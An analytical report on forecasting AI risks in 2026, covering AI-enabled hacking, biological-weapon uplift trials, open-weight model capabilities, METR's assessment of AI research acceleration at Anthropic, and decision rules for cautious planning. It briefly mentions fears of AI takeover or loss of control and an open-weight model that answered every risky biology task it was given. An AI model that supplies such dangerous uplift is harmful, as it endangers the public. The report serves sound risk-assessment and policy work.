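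Earlier, in June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

### How bad the attacks would be

In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. In early autumn Lambert argued that such warnings had been wrong, and that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had released Mythos for anyone to download in April. October then brought a flood of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, which people in the industry called "Black October". At the end of the month Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" understated the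 disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period.

The outcome so far counts against the most alarming forecasts, but it is a poor test of what would have happened if attackers had had models as strong as the best closed ones in April. Defenders had several months to use those models to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. If the warnings helped persuade defenders to hurry, they also reduced the harm that followed, which makes the warnings look exaggerated.

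Test results can overstate what an attacker will achieve. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert points out that finding the flaw is only one step in doing harm, and that a criminal would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

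Tests can also understate what attackers can do with AI. Researchers at Lyptus Research used METR's method to estimate models' time horizons for hacking, at a 50 percent success rate. One OpenAI model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when they let it process five times as much text, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At the recent rate of progress, with task length doubling every 5.7 months, that gain would normally take about ten months. Open-weight models lag by less than that in hacking, so an attacker who lets an older model process much more text may do better than a tester with a newer one.

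### Biological weapons

In the winter of 2024–25 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Most of the experts did not expect a model to match such a team before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025.

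The experts' forecast for the test was therefore at least five years too late. Their forecast of the danger is almost impossible to check, because a decade without such an epidemic would be the most likely result whether the annual risk was 0.3 percent or 1.5 percent. Over ten years, those risks add up to about 3 percent and 14 percent.

In August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if a capable attacker misused it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The study's worst-case version of the model performed below o3 in both biology and hacking. It was slightly better at biology than some existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance what such models could do. The results helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss.

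OpenAI used o3 as a benchmark because it had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. But o3 had also passed the test that the surveyed experts associated with a fivefold increase in risk, so a weaker result than o3's is reassuring only to someone who accepts OpenAI's threshold.

The study also could not set an upper limit on the capabilities of models other developers would release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, citing the safety group SaferAI, reports that by mid-2026 GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading American models on biology tasks and refused none of the risky ones it was given. OpenAI had been treating its best models as high-risk in biology since July 2025, so an open-weight model had probably reached that level within a year of the study.

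Researchers measure uplift, the extra success people have with AI compared with similar people without it, because a model's test score does not show how much the model helps a person. The table compares three trials, and a ratio above 1 means that AI helped.

| Trial | Task | Success with AI ÷ success without |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon | 2.5 |
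| Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026 | Biology problems on a computer | 4.2 |
| Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026 | A typical laboratory task | 1.4 (plausible range 0.7 to 2.6) |
| Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026 | All the core laboratory tasks | 0.8 |

In Anthropic's trial, people using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet. But each group had about ten people, and graders scored written plans that nobody tried to carry out. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices using AI sometimes outscored experts.

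In the most realistic trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory, with or without AI, on harmless tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. AI advice evidently helps novices much less with laboratory work than with answering questions about it.

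This result is reassuring about novices in 2025, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the number of successes from five to ten, chance could plausibly have explained the difference. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills the novices lacked and might gain more from good advice.

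The models in the laboratory trial were also out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026. The participants had used them in the summer of 2025, and most estimates of the open-weight lag imply that by February anyone could download a model about as good.

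## How much weight to give a pessimistic forecast of AI progress

In autumn 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that even people who fear an AI takeover mostly expect such risks in a few years rather than a few months. An official who reads the warning has to decide what to do before anyone knows whether it was right.

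A sensible first step is to work out exactly what the forecast predicts and how accurate earlier forecasts of that kind of quantity were. The official can then decide how cautious to be by comparing the consequences of planning for too little AI progress with those of planning for too much, and revise the forecast as new evidence arrives.

### Finding the right record

Warnings about AI often combine several forecasts. Christiano's warning depends on what AI will be able to do by spring, whether it will cause serious harm, and whether defences will fail. Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low since 2021, but forecasts of AI's effects on everyday work have been more accurate. US agencies usually expected new Soviet weapons too early. An official who judged the whole warning by only one of these track records would probably misjudge it.

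Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two forecasts that people often merge: that AI will soon do all AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until AI is far more capable than people. After METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, Davidson became much more confident in the first forecast but only moderately more confident in the second.

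The second forecast depends on a feedback loop in which better models do more research, which produces still better models faster. The loop could weaken if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson thinks the recent doubling rules out the strictest version of this objection, which some economists hold, but a shortage could still slow progress later.

Suppose an official gives the first forecast a 60 percent chance, and the second a 40 percent chance if the first comes true. The chance of both is 24 percent. Keeping the two estimates separate lets the official change one without changing the other. It also makes it easier to see that only the first resembles forecasts with a track record, because nobody has yet seen what happens after AI takes over AI research.

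### Choosing how cautious to be

Suppose a planner has to prepare for some quantity, such as the number of missiles an adversary will have. Each unit by which the outcome exceeds the plan costs *U*, and each unit by which the plan exceeds the outcome costs *O*. Let *q* be the probability that the outcome stays within the plan. Preparing for one more unit saves *U* with probability 1 − q and wastes *O* with probability *q*. The planner should therefore keep adding units until

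(1 − q)U = qO

which gives

q = U/(U + O)

If underestimating does nine times as much harm per unit as overestimating, *q* is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. The planner should then prepare for the 90th percentile, the level that the outcome has a 90 percent chance of not exceeding. If underestimating does three times as much harm, the planner should prepare for the 75th percentile, and if both do equal harm, for the median.

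Planning for the 99th percentile therefore makes sense only if underestimating is 99 times as harmful as overestimating. American intelligence officers who thought an overestimate would mean only some extra insurance were treating *O* as close to zero. This pushes *q* towards 1, and the formula then sets almost no limit on how high the plan should go. If Garthoff was right that American forces helped to provoke Soviet ones, *O* was larger than the officers assumed.

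The same costs can be used to score a forecast afterwards. Quantile loss, a standard score for forecasts of a percentile, gives a bound *b* and an outcome *x* the following penalty:

- q(x − b) if the outcome is above the bound
- (1 − q)(b − x) if it is not

A forecaster's expected loss is lowest when they state the percentile they really believe, and higher if they exaggerate or play down the threat. The table shows the scores for two of the missile forecasts at two levels of caution.

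| Forecast | Bound | Outcome | Loss at q = 0.9 | Loss at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, made in 1957 | 500 | 4 | 50 | 248 |
| Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970, made by the Air Force in 1964 | 900 | 1,371 | 424 | 236 |

The overestimate ratio made the 1957 forecast look far worse than the 1964 one. But for a planner who considers an underestimate nine times as harmful as an overestimate of the same size, the 1964 forecast was more than eight times as bad as the 1957 one. For a planner who considers them equally harmful, the two forecasts were about equally bad. Forecasters rarely know how their readers weigh the two errors, so they should publish several percentiles and let each reader choose one that fits. A reader who does so need not add a further safety margin.

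Forecasters' stated percentiles may also be wrong. Only 18 percent of the outcomes Wohlstetter studied were at or below the top of the official range. A planner who wants a bound that holds 90 percent of the time therefore has to check how often the forecaster's past bounds held, and widen the new one if they failed too often.

The formula assumes that every unit of error costs the same, which is roughly true of money spent on missiles. Harm from AI might instead jump once a model passes some threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a virus. The planner then needs the probability that a model passes the threshold rather than a percentile. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth buying when that probability is above *C/L*. A $1 billion precaution that would prevent a $100 billion loss is worth buying at any probability above 1 percent.

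### Updating on new evidence

A hypothetical case can show how far one year's evidence should move a forecast. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles either every four months or every seven months, and an official gives the faster rate a 20 percent chance. Over a year, capability would grow eightfold at the faster rate and about 3.3-fold at the slower one. After a year, testers report sixfold growth.

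The official needs to know how likely that report would be at each rate. Growth multiplies, so it is easier to compare the figures as natural logarithms, which are 1.79 for sixfold growth, 2.08 for eightfold and 1.19 for 3.3-fold. Suppose the errors follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 on this scale, so that a typical result is too high by about half or too low by about a third. The relative likelihoods are then

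faster rate: exp[−(1.79 − 2.08)² / (2 × 0.4²)] ≈ 0.77

slower rate: exp[−(1.79 − 1.19)² / (2 × 0.4²)] ≈ 0.32

The report is about 2.4 times as likely under the faster rate as under the slower one. The official's odds on the faster rate were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.4 gives odds of 0.6, a probability of about 38 percent. The official should take the faster rate much more seriously than before but still think the slower one more likely.

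The answer depends heavily on how good the measurement is:

| Log error | Weight on the faster rate after the report |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% |
| 0.4 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 24% |

Real measurements of AI can be very noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) describes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its limits. If that was a 95 percent interval, the log error was about 0.66. In the invented case, a measurement with an error of that size would raise the weight on the faster rate only from 20 to 26 percent.

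A change in belief doesn't always call for a change of plan. With only two possible rates, a planner should prepare for the faster one if its probability is above 1 − q. If underpreparing is nine times as bad as overpreparing, that threshold is 10 percent, so the planner should have been preparing for eightfold growth from the start, and the report doesn't change the plan. If underpreparing is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25 percent, so the planner should prepare for the slower rate at first and switch to the faster one after the report.

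It helps to write down a starting probability, with a date, before the evidence arrives, because people easily forget what they used to think and can count the same evidence twice. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz updated only slightly after METR's report on Anthropic, because people inside the companies had long been giving similar warnings. Someone who had already taken those warnings into account had less reason to update than someone who had dismissed them. A dozen alarmed commentaries on METR's report are also only one piece of evidence, much as about 100 reports on Iraq's weapons came from one man, Curveball.

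### How far the military record applies

People who forecast AI progress work under different conditions from the analysts who forecast Soviet missiles.

| | Soviet missiles around 1960 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can measure | Photographs of part of the country | Any released model |
| What they can't see | Most factories, and the leaders' plans | Unreleased models and much of the companies' data |
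| Who decides how fast to go | One government | Several competing companies |
| Usual wait before a forecast can be checked | Several years | Often less than a year |
| Main dispute about the measure | How many there are | What a high score means |

The number of developers matters because forecasts of AI progress are usually about the best model from any company. If four companies each have an independent 30 percent chance of reaching some milestone this year, the chance that at least one does is 76 percent. Technical trouble at one company therefore delays the milestone much less than trouble with a Soviet missile delayed the Soviet force. But the companies use similar methods, so an obstacle that stopped one might stop them all.

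AI developers might also agree to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed it, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A slowdown could make AI forecasts wrong, much as the Soviet decision to wait made the 1957 missile forecast wrong. Forecasters should therefore give separate figures with and without a slowdown.

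#### Models that nobody outside has tested

Public measurements cover only the models that companies release, but an acceleration would show up first in models that outsiders can't test. The lack of a clear acceleration in public data was therefore weak evidence against one. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR found that such models were behind much of the company's faster progress. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that ability had jumped once but the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. The data on internal models made that argument much harder to maintain.

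METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing what was driving the speed-up could give other companies "a road map". Anthropic would want to protect valuable methods whether or not they pointed to something dangerous, so the redactions alone are little reason for alarm.

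They do make readers depend on METR's judgment. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it needs their permission to see anything, and Mother Jones reports that this makes critics doubt it can act as a check on Anthropic. Even so, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much progress was speeding up.

The published figures are also uncertain. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a general index of ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models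 might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. For a forecast of the whole industry, 1.4 is probably the better starting point.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. METR thought AI itself caused most of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. Anthropic could have spent more on staff or experiments without spending more on training, so METR's finding about computing power doesn't refute theirs. The cause matters for the forecast because spending can't keep growing faster indefinitely, whereas a speed-up caused by AI could lead to further speed-ups.

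Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Two straight trends fit the data best. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. That pattern looks more like a change from one kind of model to another than like growth that keeps getting faster. A forecaster who concluded from it that progress will keep accelerating would repeat the mistake CIA analysts made after the Soviet build-up of the late 1960s.

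#### Scores and real work

The main uncertainty about a missile forecast was whether the missiles existed, but people can agree on an AI model's test score and still disagree about what the model can do. In November METR published a review of public models and wrote in its title that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

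Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI models can do reliably with data from inside two AI companies. OpenAI's models were 80 percent reliable on the company's own tasks only up to about 16 minutes of human work, after Naam adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Google's figure was about nine minutes. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long.

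Part of this gap comes from how testers measure the length of a task. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam reports that a specialist might finish up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. The full 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If performance on real work improved as fast as it does on the benchmarks, models would close the gap in about 20 months at one doubling every four months, or about three years at one every seven. Naam argues that it is improving much more slowly, at least according to OpenAI's data from June to October.

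The same company's data look more impressive at a lower standard of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

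Which standard to use depends on the threat. A planner worried about hacking should give more weight to the 50 percent figures, because a hacker who can try the same attack on 100 companies may do well with a tool that usually fails. The 80 percent figures should matter more to a planner worried about AI taking over AI research. A company that wants AI to run its research without supervision needs far more reliability, since one unnoticed mistake can spoil weeks of work.

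There is a similar gap between how productive people feel and how fast models improve. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, while METR estimated that the pace of progress had only about doubled. Either the staff were exaggerating or most of their extra work did not lead to better models. A forecaster who treated their answers as a measure of AI progress would be far too pessimistic.

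AI forecasters therefore get quick feedback mainly on their predictions of benchmark scores. A forecast that AI will soon run a laboratory's research, or enable a disaster, is more like the old military forecasts, because outsiders can see only part of the evidence and the first clear test may come too late to be useful.

### Planning for the worst

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that governments should prepare for the worst case because they often foresee the forces behind a crisis but fail to plan for its most difficult form. Their examples include the attacks of September 11 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They don't claim that the worst case is likely. They write that nobody can know how AI will develop, so leaders, whether or not they expect rapid progress, should prepare for events that could force them to change strategy this decade.

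The think tank CNAS (2025) similarly argued that uncertainty about whether AI will match or surpass human intelligence doesn't excuse policymakers from taking precautions. American planners made the same argument from prudence about Soviet missiles, and it is no better evidence here that the danger is likely. An official who accepts it should therefore record the forecast and the plan separately, for example a 38 percent chance of the faster rate and a plan that allows for eightfold growth. If the report to ministers contains only the plan, they will probably mistake it for the forecast.

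Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think capability forecasts leave out too much. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a speed set mainly by how fast people and organisations change. If a model finds new drugs quickly, for example, they will cure few people until they have gone through clinical trials, which take years. This view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

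They take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously but doubt that current tests measure it well, because most use tasks whose answers are easy to check. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which will give forecasters the evidence they need of what AI can do at each date.

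Their argument is stronger for AI's benefits than for its misuse, because a hospital has to satisfy regulators before it uses a new system and a criminal doesn't. Attackers face other obstacles, though. In the biology trial, AI advice didn't make up for the novices' lack of laboratory skill. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want governments to work harder on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

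Resilience is a fairly safe investment because much of it is useful even if the pessimistic forecast is wrong. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* looks for such "no regret" investments and concludes that governments need to develop the tools for a crisis long before it starts. In the cost formula, a low *O* justifies planning for a high percentile. Repairing old software or stocking protective masks has a low *O*, whereas halting all AI development would have a much higher *O* if the danger proved small.

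#### The costs of overreacting

Some responses to a worst-case forecast could make the worst case more likely. A Foreign Affairs article (2019) argued that the real danger for each country was that fear of a race would lead everyone to rush unsafe AI systems into use, rather than that it would fall behind. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) compares such a race to the nuclear arms race, which brought the United States closer to destruction than it had ever been, even though the country had started with a monopoly on the bomb.

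Assuming the worst is not enough to settle a policy, because people disagree about what the worst is. Someone who most fears China reaching superhuman AI first might advise speeding up development, which would increase the danger that some country loses control of such a system. Chorev and Predd want the United States both to reduce the risks and to strengthen its competitive position, and those aims can conflict. A planner should list the main disasters separately and check whether a precaution against one makes another more likely.

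Detailed scenarios can also lead people to neglect probabilities. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) warns policymakers against using fictional scenarios, war games and worst-case planning to predict the effects of AI. A vivid story about one possible future can help people notice a gap in their plans, but it doesn't help them tell whether that future has a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of happening.

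Acting too early has drawbacks even when the danger is real. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) writes that rules based on a poor understanding of the risks could be badly designed and hold back progress, but that thorough research could easily take decades. He proposes that companies adopt rough safety measures early and keep revising them. Many companies have done this with "if-then commitments", which are promises to take certain precautions if their models reach a certain level of ability.

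Such commitments let a company prepare for a pessimistic forecast without believing it, and delay the most expensive steps until there is evidence for them. They work only if people can tell when a model has reached the agreed level. After METR's report, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Naam, writing the same month, took Anthropic to be saying that AI would soon double the company's pace of progress. METR's estimate was too uncertain to settle whether the pace had doubled. A company that ties a costly precaution to such a threshold should decide in advance who will measure whether it has been crossed, and whether to act when the threshold falls within the estimate's range of error.
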